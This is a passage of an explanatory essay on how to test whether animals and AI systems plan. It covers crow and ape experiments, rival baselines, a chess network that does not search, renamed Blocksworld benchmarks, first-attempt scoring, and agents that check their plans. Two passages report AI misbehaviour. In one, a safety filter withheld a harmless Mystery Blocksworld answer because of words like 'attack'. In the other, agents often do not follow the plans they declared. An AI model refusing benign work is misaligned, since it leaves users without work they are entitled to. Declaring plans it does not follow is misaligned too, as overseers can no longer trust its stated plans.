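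Brea and colleagues compared this learner with a rival that replays remembered events before deciding where to store food. Over 28 published experiments, the learner without replay did at least as well. The evidence is weaker because they fitted the models to each experiment separately, and a single set of parameters could not capture how much results varied between experiments. Their simulations also suggest that many of the original studies were small. With as many simulated birds as real ones, only about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the significance level of the key result. With ten times as many simulated birds, 85% to 90% did. The scrub jay finding may therefore have failed to replicate in Canada jays only because six birds were too few.

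Learners without foresight have trouble finding long sequences of actions. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, still favour associative explanations of the planning studies, but they also calculate how many attempts blind exploration takes. An animal with m behaviours can try mˡ sequences of length l. If r of them lead to a reward, it needs about mˡ/r attempts to find one. With ten behaviours and one rewarded sequence, that means 1,000 attempts for three steps and 10 billion for ten. Inborn tendencies, or training that rewards the last step first, can greatly reduce this number. A long, untrained sequence produced on the first attempt would therefore be much harder to explain by association than an animal's choice of a stone it had already used.

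### Crows that had to ignore a useful tool

Most spoon tests offer one object that has led to food and several that have not, so a subject can pass just by choosing the object it has learned to value. A study of children, which Boeckle and colleagues cite, removed this shortcut by offering two valued objects, only one of which solved the problem the children had just seen. Children under five chose between them at random, although they clearly remembered the problem.

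Boeckle and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar test. Their team, which included researchers who had defended planning in animals and others who had doubted it, preregistered the design. They first trained the crows to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook to operate a food dispenser.

The crows then learned a routine using only the tube. Each crow looked at the baited tube for a minute, then moved to a compartment where it could not see the tube. Five minutes later, it could take one of five objects from a tray: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of food. After another ten minutes, it could return to the tube. When the tube held meat, which crows prefer to apple, the right choice was the stick. When the tube held only apple, the food on the tray was meat, and the right choice was to take it at once. Four of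 the nine crows that began training learned both parts.

In the test, the crows saw the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. The stone was useful only for the platform, and the hook only for the dispenser. The stick, which had earned them the most food in the routine, was never correct. Lind's learner assigns a single value to each object, so it should have kept taking the stick.

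The four crows chose correctly on 9, 7, 7 and 3 of their 10 trials, and guessing among five objects would give 2 correct choices on average. The probability of getting at least five right by guessing is 0.033. Boeckle and colleagues give it as 0.026, which is the probability of getting exactly five right. The error does not affect the result, because the probability of getting seven or more right by guessing is less than one in a thousand.

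The assumed chance level matters more. The crows had ignored the ball and the food, perhaps because training had taught them to, so Boeckle and colleagues also recalculated chance for three options. The same three crows still did better than chance. If a crow had given up on the stick and guessed between the stone and the hook, it would score seven or more about 17% of the time and nine or more about 1%. On that stricter assumption, only the best crow's score is convincing.

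Boeckle and colleagues think that association is an unlikely explanation, but accept that they cannot exclude it. They point out that the crows had learned the routine with a different apparatus, that the useful tool changed between trials, and that there were gaps before and after the choice. But the crows already knew that stones work on the platform and hooks in the dispenser. Seeing the platform could have made the stone more attractive for a while, without the crow expecting to see the platform again. The five-minute gap does not distinguish planning from association, because a crow that plans also has to remember which apparatus it saw.

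Boeckle and colleagues propose a control that could distinguish foresight from association. The experimenter would remove or destroy the apparatus while the crow watched, then offer the same five objects. A crow that expects to use the tool should now take the food, while a crow drawn to the tool by association should still take the tool.

### Running rival baselines on AI systems

The animal debate went on for years before anyone checked what a learner without foresight would do in the same experiments. For AI systems this check is easy, because the test is already a program. A tester can run a rival baseline, meaning a system known not to plan, on exactly the same problems. Four are useful for almost any planning test:

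- Nearest-match retrieval finds the solved problem most like the new one and returns its answer, changing the names if necessary. If it does well, the problems are too close to old ones.
- A one-step greedy policy gives each available action a score and takes the best, without generating any later states. If it does well, a good sense of which moves look promising is enough.
- A reward learner without a model, such as Lind's, gets the same training as the system under test. If it does well, learned values are enough.
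- Blind search gets the rules of the task and the same computing budget as the system. If it does well, the problems are small enough to solve by enumeration.

Blind search plans in the broad sense, but it belongs on the list because a tester may want to know whether the system's search is guided. A random agent is also useful for setting the chance level. In the seven-room maze, an agent that moves at random but never turns back takes the shortest route one time in four.

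*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a simulated arena in which AI agents can take tests modelled on animal experiments. In one task, an agent has to collect ten pieces of food before its health runs out. The researchers ran four agents on it: one that acted at random, one that followed a few handwritten rules, PPO, which learns from reward without a model of its surroundings, and Dreamer-v3, which learns such a model. The rule-following agent just headed for food it could detect and veered left or right when it got stuck.

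Over 100 attempts each, the other three agents clearly beat the random one, and Dreamer-v3 did not differ significantly from the handwritten rules. Dreamer-v3's designers built a world model into it, but its success at this task would not have revealed that. A tester who had used only the random agent for comparison could easily have taken the high score as a sign of something more sophisticated.

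Overall scores can also hide how a system does on the problems that matter. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 problems, including 68 of the 70 that at least one baseline solves. It has then solved only 12 of the 30 that no baseline could, and its score on those 30, the problems that bear on planning, is 40% rather than 80%. The other 68 successes do not count against planning, since a planner solves easy problems too.

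The baselines also have to be strong. The learner without the second update rule was easy to beat, and a crude retrieval program or a badly trained reward learner would be just as easy. A strong baseline is particularly hard to build for a large language model, because a tester cannot reproduce the model's training when the company has not published it. The best available substitute may be to search a very large collection of public text for similar solved problems. Even a system that beats every baseline may be using some method other than planning that nobody thought to include.

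### A chess network that does not search

A chess program from 2024 shows how good a one-step greedy policy can be. Chess programs had been beating the best human players for decades, but they relied on searching through future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how well a network could play without explicit search.

The researchers took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program makes a prediction for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest one. It doesn't generate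 the position that would follow or the opponent's reply.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, solved 95.6% using search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the network's training data, so it cannot have been recalling stored answers to most of them.

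The network's rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because programs play on in lost positions where people resign, or because they punish tactical mistakes more reliably. The network also had help from Stockfish, which checked its top five moves and picked one when all five seemed practically certain to win. Ruoss and colleagues added this step because the network tended to switch between different ways of winning. It had no access to the game's earlier moves, and so no record of which way it had started on.

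Explicit search still makes a large difference. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the open-source program Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it used only its network's evaluations of positions and 2858 when it also searched. AlphaZero was rated 1992 without search and 2470 with it. A player rated more than 400 points above an opponent can expect to score over 90% against them. The tournament ratings are not comparable with those from Lichess.

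"Amortized planning" in the paper's title means doing the heavy computation in advance, during training, so that each later decision needs little. Stockfish searched to produce the estimates, but it is less clear what the network learned from them. The network may recognise features of a position that usually go with winning, or its layers may carry out some approximate look-ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, since more layers could allow more steps of calculation. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, and it fell slightly with thirty-two. More layers therefore helped up to a point, although the network with four did worse than the one with two. The overall gain would fit internal look-ahead, but recognising complicated features may also take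 many layers.

Strong play therefore does not show whether a network looks ahead. Neither does the absence of a search program around it, since researchers have found evidence of look-ahead inside the network that Leela uses. A greedy policy can solve the great majority of ordinary chess puzzles, so the few hundred that this policy failed to solve would be a better place for testers to start.

### Giving too much credit or too little

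Rival baselines protect mainly against giving a system too much credit. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn that researchers also make the opposite mistake. Their example of too much credit is Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues its owner gave unknowingly. Similarly, image classifiers matched or beat people at naming objects, which suggested that they recognised objects as people do, until researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make them fail.

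Early experiments probably gave dogs too little credit. A researcher hid a reward in a container, moved the container, left the reward somewhere out of sight and showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and other tasks suggest that they do have the ability. Language models have had similar trouble with large sums. They read text in chunks, which can split long numbers in awkward places, and splitting the digits from right to left greatly improves their arithmetic.

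Testers therefore need to consider rival explanations for a failed planning test too. The chess network may have drifted in won positions because of its training data, rather than because it cannot look ahead. The data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so training did not favor the faster one. To find out which caused the drifting, a tester could retrain the network with higher values for quicker wins and see whether it still drifts.

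## Building problems the system cannot have memorised

Even a strong retrieval baseline may miss a solved problem that a large language model remembers, so testers also build problems that the model cannot have met. What these show depends on what is new about them:

- A new instance keeps the rules and vocabulary of a known problem but changes the start or the goal. If the system succeeds, it is not repeating a stored answer, though it may be applying a routine that works for every problem of that type. If it fails, its routine may cover only some instances, or the problem may be too long for it.
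- A renamed problem keeps the start, the goal and the rules but uses different words for them. Success shows that the system does not depend on the familiar words. Failure may mean that it was retrieving answers by those words, or that it had trouble reading the new ones.
- A problem with new rules changes what the actions do or when they are possible, so that a familiar plan stops working. Success shows that the rules in front of the system affect what it chooses, which is hard to explain by retrieval. Failure may mean that it fell back on the familiar plan, but also that it overlooked the new rule or found the problem harder.

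### One Blocksworld problem in three versions

In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack a block from another. Each action has preconditions. To pick up a block, for example, the arm must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

Suppose C sits on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The arm could put B on C straight away, which achieves half the goal. But A would then be at the bottom of the pile, and the arm would have to take B and C off to reach it. The shortest plan takes six actions and starts by moving C onto the table.

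The table compares that plan with the same plan after every action is renamed, and with the plan for a version of the problem that has a new rule. The new names come from Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of the problem that also renames the conditions. There, the arm can "attack" an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of the object and "harmony" is true. The version with the new rule forbids putting C on the table and adds a block D, which stands on the table with nothing on top of it.

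| Step | Original | Renamed | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | Unstack C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | Stack C on D |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B | Pick up B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C | Stack B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A | Pick up A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | Stack A on B |

Under the new rule, the familiar plan fails at its second action. Stacking C on D gives a six-action solution again, and no other plan is as short.

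The original problem would be a poor test on its own. Planning researchers call it the Sussman anomaly, and it has been in textbooks for decades, so it probably appears many times in a large language model's training data. A system can also solve it with a simple routine, putting every block on the table and then building the goal tower from the bottom up. This routine produces the six actions in the first column and works on ordinary Blocksworld problems of any size, so a system that has learned it can solve any number of new instances without comparing alternatives. Banning C from the table prevents both the routine and the memorised answer from working.

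### PlanBench and its disguised version

The best-known collection of such problems for language models is *PlanBench* (2022). Its Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. The model reads the rules and the problem in English and writes a plan. A program then checks that every action is legal and that the plan achieves the goal.

Early models did badly even with the usual names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) found that only about 3% of the plans from GPT-3 and BLOOM ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 was better at plain Blocksworld, but it solved only 26 of 600 problems when misleading words replaced the usual names, and 12 when the new names were random. *PlanBench* treats this as a sign that GPT-4's score on plain Blocksworld came more from pattern matching than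 from reasoning.

OpenAI's o1-preview made that conclusion harder to apply to newer models. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random names. On 200 problems from a second domain, which offered more possible actions at each step, it solved 94% with the usual names and 52% with disguised names. Its score on plain Blocksworld also fell quickly on a set of 110 harder problems, so its high score on the original set depended partly on the small size of those problems.

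These models are now several generations old, and the benchmark's problems have been public since 2022. Later models may have trained on the problems, on posted solutions, or on explanations that "attack" means "pick up". Testers call this contamination, and it can make the disguised problems as familiar to a model as the originals.

Generating new problems of the same size gives only limited protection against memorisation. If the goal fixes the position of every block and the blocks' names don't matter, there are just 2,111 different five-block problems. A model's training data could include a large share of them in some form. Such problems are also easy for blind search, because five blocks and an arm can be in only 866 states.

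Researchers who train the model themselves can limit what it can memorise. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) cut the training set from 70,000 problems to 4,000 per domain, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. It then tested the model separately on two domains absent from training and on two domains with disguised names. Separate tests are useful because a model may handle new names but not new rules, or the reverse.

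### Newer models on fresh problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the most thorough comparison of recent models on plain and disguised problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since updated with models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some Blocksworld tasks have as many as 477 blocks, far too many for the same problem to have appeared in a model's training data.

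Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, conditions and objects. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners for up to 30 minutes per task, including Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| System | Usual names | Random names | Change |
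|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The strongest model solved about as many disguised tasks as the classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, so the model's success cannot depend mainly on familiar words. However, it wrote substantially more reasoning text when the names were random. The comparison is also uneven because the planner ran on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

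Differences of a few tasks probably mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with the usual names and 39 with random ones, though the random names are unlikely to have helped. The much larger drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 need an explanation.

### What a fall in score can mean

If a model does worse when a problem's familiar words are replaced with unfamiliar ones, the simplest explanation is approximate retrieval. But unfamiliar words also make the rules harder to read, and a model has to read the rules before it can plan.

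In an October 2026 experiment reported in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi tested how names affect planning. They gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and condition names with meaningless tokens. This didn't change the legal moves or the shortest plans. The model produced valid plans for 27 problems (67.5%) with the usual names and 16 (40.0%) with all of them replaced.

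Forty problems is a small sample, and the confidence intervals, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly. Both conditions used the same problems, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many the model solved only after the renaming. A fall this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times if there were no such problems, and about once in ten if there were as many as the totals allow. When Debnath and colleagues compared two separately generated sets of 40 problems, the same model solved 30% with the usual names and 35% with new ones. That comparison is weaker because the two sets contained different problems, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact size of the fall. The result is also weak evidence about the strongest current models, since Qwen 2.5-72B dates from 2024.

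Even if the fall in scores is real, the model may plan as well as before. Debnath and colleagues trace the extra failures to actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state. Their scoring also rejected any action name not in the renamed problem, so a model that wrote "pick up" instead of the new token failed even if it had chosen the right action. A tester can check for this by translating familiar names into the new tokens and scoring the plan again.

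Small reading errors can greatly reduce a system's score on long plans. Suppose that a system applies each rule correctly 99% of the time with familiar names and 95% of the time with new ones, and that one mistake ruins the plan. Its chance of completing a six-action plan drops from 94% to 74% (0.99⁶ and 0.95⁶), and its chance of completing a 16-action plan drops from 85% to 44%. The system could therefore lose almost half its score on long problems by misapplying one rule in twenty, even if it chooses actions the same way as before.

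Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names that most harm a model's planning. They trained a small language model to invent names and rewarded it when a stronger model's plan failed. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 89% of the time with the usual names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the invented names. The further fall with invented names suggests that some words interfere with reading the problem, although they might also prompt the model to retrieve the wrong pattern. If familiar words only prompted retrieval, the choice of replacement should have mattered little.

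To separate interpretation from planning, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 what each invented name in a problem meant, rewrote the problem using its answers and asked it to plan again. They did this mainly on a task in which an agent moves through a grid to a given object, where the invented names had cut the model's success from 97% to 29%. The model recovered most of the meanings and then usually produced a working plan. It also recovered most of them on Blocksworld, though slightly fewer. It evidently had enough information to understand the problem, but often failed when it had to interpret the names and plan at the same time.

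The translation puts familiar words back into the problem, so a model that retrieved answers by those words would also regain its score. This control therefore shows that the model could work out the rules, but not that it used them to plan.

A better way to check understanding is to keep the new names and ask which actions are possible in a given state, or what state results from a given sequence of actions. The benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues proposed in 2023 includes questions of the second type, which a program can mark. If the system answers nearly all of them correctly but still cannot find a plan, misreading is unlikely to explain the failure. If it gets many wrong, its planning score shows little about its ability to plan, and concluding that it cannot plan would repeat the mistake researchers made with dogs.

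It also helps to use readable names from another setting. Blocks could become containers on a dock, with "hoist" and "lower" as actions. If performance falls with random strings but not with these names, that suggests the system has trouble reading the strings. A similar fall with both fits retrieval better.

Testers should count missing answers separately from wrong ones, because an answer can be missing for reasons unrelated to planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a response to Mystery Blocksworld from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contains no plan because a safety filter stopped it, rating it a medium risk for dangerous content. The problem's vocabulary, which includes "attack" and "pain", probably triggered the filter.

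Relying on the meaning of words is not always a fault. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested a classical planner on household tasks in which the goal and the actions used different words, such as "heated" and "toast". The planner solved 44% of them, and none of the Blocksworld problems with the same kind of mismatch. A system built around a language model solved 98% to 100%, although it could use a checker and repair its plans repeatedly.

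### What success after renaming can mean

A model that succeeds on a renamed problem may have recognised it and translated it back. Corrêa and colleagues found signs of this in the reasoning text of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure, but never the other four.

The model's total fell from 104 to 97 on the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others, a loss of seven tasks in each case. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost much more on the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence against translation as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a model may use a remembered method without naming the problem it came from.

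Some of the unrecognised domains also suit a learned routine. In Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts), the same few actions repeat many times. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all of these tasks, with or without the usual names. In Blocksworld, it often described the routine of putting every block on the table first. With the usual names, it solved only 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, where one bad push can make the goal unreachable, and 16 of 45 tasks that involve coordinating planetary rovers. Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of the Sokoban tasks and 31 of the rover tasks.

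Changing a problem's setting can disguise it more thoroughly than changing its names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) turned Blocksworld into a puzzle about a network of nodes. A root node replaced the table, a transfer node replaced the arm, and the actions attached and detached nodes. The puzzle used readable words but never mentioned blocks or towers.

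Across three sets totalling 124 problems, Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 in the Blocksworld version and 41 in the network version. Familiarity with stories about blocks therefore made little difference to how many it solved. But the two versions have the same structure, so a routine for one also works for the other.

Testers can ask the system whether the problem resembles one it has memorised, but only after it has answered, because asking earlier would give it a hint. A stronger control is to change the problem so that recognising the original no longer helps.

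### Changing the rules

The ban on putting C on the table does this, because a system that translates the problem back into ordinary Blocksworld and recalls the usual plan will make an illegal move. To succeed, it has to detect that this move is banned and find another place for C that doesn't block the later steps. Putting C on B, for example, is legal but covers a block that the arm needs next.

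Models that do well on standard problems can have trouble with added rules. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) added constraints to several familiar domains. DeepSeek models had handled a set of large Blocksworld problems well, but the constraints cut their performance by more than 50%. The study also added constraints to a renamed Blocksworld, where it is harder for a model to succeed by recalling the original.

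A fall like this is consistent with retrieval, but a constraint also lengthens the description and can make the problem harder for any planner. Two more versions of the example help separate these causes. The first includes D and a harmless rule, such as a ban on putting D on A. The old plan still works, so a fall in score must come from the extra block or the extra text. The second bans putting C on the table and leaves out D. No plan exists, because C has to be at the bottom of the finished tower, which has to stand on the table. A system that gives the old plan in all three versions is ignoring the rules. One that keeps the old plan under the harmless rule, puts C on D when it must, and reports that the last version is impossible is much more likely to be working out consequences.

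The tester should also ask directly whether C may go on the table. If the system says no and then puts it there, it read the rule but did not apply it. Success is evidence against retrieval but not for guided planning, because blind search would also pass this test.

One altered problem is not enough, because a model could have learned the workaround from common advice such as "If you can't put it on the table, put it on something else." It is safer to generate many different rules and check by computer that each one makes the familiar plan fail but leaves a solution of similar length. If the new solution were longer, a model might fail for that reason alone.

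### Whether the plan is the shortest possible

The studies above mostly count a plan as correct if it reaches the goal, even if it includes unnecessary actions. Bohnet and colleagues also checked whether Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan, which can reveal something about the model's method.

In most of their problems, each block needed for the goal starts in a different tower. Every block on top of a needed one takes two actions to clear, and every needed block except the one at the base takes two actions to put in place. If there are T needed blocks and dᵢ blocks lie on top of the i-th, the shortest plan has 2 × Σdᵢ + 2 × (T − 1) actions. In one of their simpler problems, the goal is to put one block on top of another, where seven blocks initially cover the first and three cover the second. The shortest plan therefore has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

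When Gemini 3 Pro solved these problems, its plan was usually the shortest possible. In a set where the number of towers, their height and the number of needed blocks all grew together, it solved 16 of 33 problems, all with the fewest possible actions. A simple routine also produces the shortest plans, so the model need not have compared plans carefully to find them. The routine takes the needed blocks in order, clears whatever is on top of each one and moves it into place. The formula counts the actions this takes.

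The more revealing problems have two needed blocks in each tower. The shortest plan then moves some blocks directly onto the goal tower, while a routine that clears each tower onto the table has to pick them up again later. Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 18 of 50 such problems, but only five were the shortest. Most of the other 13 had about a quarter to a third more actions than necessary. In a similar set with one needed block per tower, it found valid plans for 14 of 43 problems, and nine were the shortest. The study's main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both sets, which does not match these counts.

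Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model has learned an efficient strategy for towers that don't affect one another and falls back on a less efficient one when they do. That seems reasonable, and it means that even a perfectly efficient plan may come from a routine. To tell planning from a routine, a tester needs problems in which the routine reaches the goal but wastes actions. The three-block example becomes such a problem if the goal is only to have B on C. Putting B straight onto C takes two actions, while a system that first puts every block on the table needs four.

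Wasted actions are not good evidence against planning, though. The classical planner LAMA, which certainly searches, often returns a longer plan than necessary to save time. On a problem with 12 towers and two needed blocks in each, LAMA's plan had 260 actions, Gemini 3 Pro's had 182, and the shortest possible plan had 152.

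## Scoring first attempts and excluding trial and error

A system can solve a problem it has never met by trial and error, if it gets enough tries. Testers exclude this by using the first-attempt score: the share of new problems that the system solves with its first complete answer and no feedback. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the system the rules, the start and the goal, and ask for the whole sequence of actions at once. If it sends one move at a time and sees the result of each, it can correct its course along the way.
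2. Score the first complete answer and ignore any later ones. Don't ask "are you sure?", because people tend to ask that after a mistake, and a model may take it as a hint.
3. Clear the conversation, saved notes and files before the next problem.
4. Use many different problems. A score of 60% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and on 1,000 problems about 3.
5. Switch off any tool that can run code or simulate the task, or record every call to it. A system that runs 500 plans through a simulator and submits the one that worked has made 500 attempts, although the tester sees only one.

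The last step is hard to enforce with commercial models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, acknowledges in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the models it tests could be using their own tools behind the interface. A model may also try out and reject plans in the text it writes before answering, but that is internal search and doesn't break the rules.

### How repeated tries raise a score

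Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, and a checker rejects wrong answers and lets it try again. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one try. With ten tries, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The random agent in the seven-room maze, which takes the shortest route one time in four, would have a 94% chance of finding it within ten tries.

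Tries are not always independent. If a system always solves the same 20% of problems and never solves the rest, its score is still 20% after ten tries. Two systems with the same first-attempt score can therefore have very different ten-try scores, and the higher one may reflect only more varied guessing.

A checker that identifies the mistake helps even more. If a problem has a single correct plan of six actions, with four options at each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans, and a system that guesses whole plans will usually need thousands of tries. But if the checker identifies the first wrong action, each failure eliminates one option at that step. The system can make at most three mistakes per step, so it needs no more than 19 tries, even if it has no information about what any action does.

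Repeating a problem is fine if the tester resets the system each time, so that every try is a first attempt. The tester should then report the average, not the best result. The spread also distinguishes problems the system solves reliably from those it solves occasionally.

### What a reset cannot undo

Resetting a system does not undo its training, which may have included a great deal of trial and error on similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen with the foundation's earlier puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this over millions of puzzles could leave the model little to work out when given a new one.

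The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. The puzzles use numbers for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt gave no colour code and did not name the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but not that it had seen the private ones in the test.

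An AI system's first attempt at a test problem may come after thousands of attempts at similar problems, so the tester still needs to change the rules and compare the system with rival baselines.

### Planning in advance and choosing step by step

Asking for the whole plan at once is a demanding test, because the system has to work out later states before it sees any of them. *A novel test of planning ability* (Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell, 2013) compared this with step-by-step choice in orangutans and bonobos. The test used a box with rotating paddles on three levels. When an ape turned the paddle holding a piece of food, the food slid down towards four exits, only one of which was open. Food that reached a blocked exit was lost, so the apes could not easily correct a mistake.

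In the advance-planning version, the lower paddles were already tilted, and on many trials the food would slide to a blocked exit unless the ape first reset one or two of them. The nine apes solved 7 of the 293 trials that required resetting one paddle and none of the 209 that required resetting two. In the step-by-step version, every paddle started flat, so the food stopped at each level and the ape could look again before choosing. Ten apes, seven of them from the advance-planning version, solved about 72% of the trials that needed two or three turns. Guessing would have solved 12.5% to 50% of them, depending on the layout.

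Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that great apes can plan step by step but not in advance. The claim that they can't plan in advance is uncertain, because the apes may have failed for other reasons. The bonobos turned only the paddle with the food on it on 98% of trials, and the orangutans did so on 85%. They may have found it hard to leave visible food alone while they prepared the other paddles. Some trials in the advance-planning version needed a single turn and no preparation, and only one ape did better than chance even on those, so something besides the need to prepare must have contributed to the failures.

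The first half is uncertain too. An ape could solve many of the step-by-step trials by always turning the food towards the open exit, which is a one-step greedy policy. Tecwyn did see orangutans sometimes turn the food away from the exit to use another route, but this was an informal observation.

Even adults often fail to plan in advance when they don't have to. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) put a small bucket containing a reward at the bottom of a tube and sealed the top of the tube with foil. Participants needed one tool to pierce the foil and then a hook to lift out the bucket. They chose from these tools and two useless strips of paper, and passed if they picked exactly the two right tools before using either.

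At most 13% of any group of four- or five-year-olds passed, although every five-year-old in the first experiment eventually got the reward. All of the adults got the reward, but 67% passed when the tube was in view and 27% when it was in another room.

The adults could clearly plan a two-step task, but they could also go back for another tool, so they lost little by taking only one at first. When Martin-Ordas told a new group that they could choose only once, the share who passed with the tube in another room rose to 46%. Another third of that group took three or four tools, which was sensible but counted as a failure. The study is small, with about 15 adults in each condition, but it shows that a test of advance planning can easily miss an ability the subjects have.

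Failure to produce a whole plan is weak evidence that an AI system cannot plan. The tester should tell the system that mistakes are final, then run comparable problems in both formats, whole-plan and step-by-step. If a system does well only step by step, it may be planning again after each move, or it may be picking whichever move looks best. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by using problems in which the most attractive move ruins the attempt. In Sokoban, for example, the push that brings a box closest to its target may trap it against a wall. A system that picks whichever move looks best will make that push in either format.

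### Agents that check their plans before acting

AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, usually work step by step and can often test a plan before carrying it out. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) counted how often one agent did this. They connected OpenAI's o3 model to a Blocksworld simulator and gave it 50 problems in five categories. One tool checked whether a proposed plan was legal and, if not, reported the first illegal action and what was wrong with it. They instructed the agent to correct its plan and check it again before moving any blocks.

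| Type of problem | Average planning attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Every move can put a block in its final place | 1.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Some blocks must first move out of the way | 1.7 | 7 of 10 |
| No solution exists | 1.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Block sizes limit what can go on what | 2.2 | 7 of 10 |
| Only the top two blocks of each stack are visible | 3.1 | 6 of 10 |

The share solved can include problems the agent solved only after repairing its plan, so it is not a first-attempt score. Testers can't work out that score from the average number of attempts either, because an average of 2.2 could mean that nearly every problem took two attempts, or that most took one and a few took many. Testers should therefore record the number of attempts for each problem and whether the first plan would have worked.

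More attempts do not always indicate worse planning. When some blocks are hidden, no planner can be sure of a complete plan at the start, so revising it is part of the task. A legal plan can also fail. On the easiest problems, almost all first plans passed the check, but the agent failed two of the ten problems. The perfect score on impossible problems may overstate the agent's ability to recognize them, because it sometimes called solvable problems impossible. Jobs and colleagues ran each problem only once, so differences of one or two problems between categories mean little.

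An agent that can check its plan may also submit a rough draft first, much as the adults took one tool when they could go back for another. Running the same problems without the checking tool would show how much the agent depends on it.

### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

An agent that writes out a plan and then reaches the goal may not have followed the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for household, web and programming tasks. Each model then repeatedly chose an action, took it and saw the result. It could see its plan but did not have to follow it. A program counted the plan as followed if every step the program could check happened in the declared order, even if the model took other actions in between.

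On three of the four sets of tasks, the models kept their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. (The paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 22%, but its detailed results include one of 12%.) On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68%. The models kept longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept 36% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

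These figures are rough, because it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

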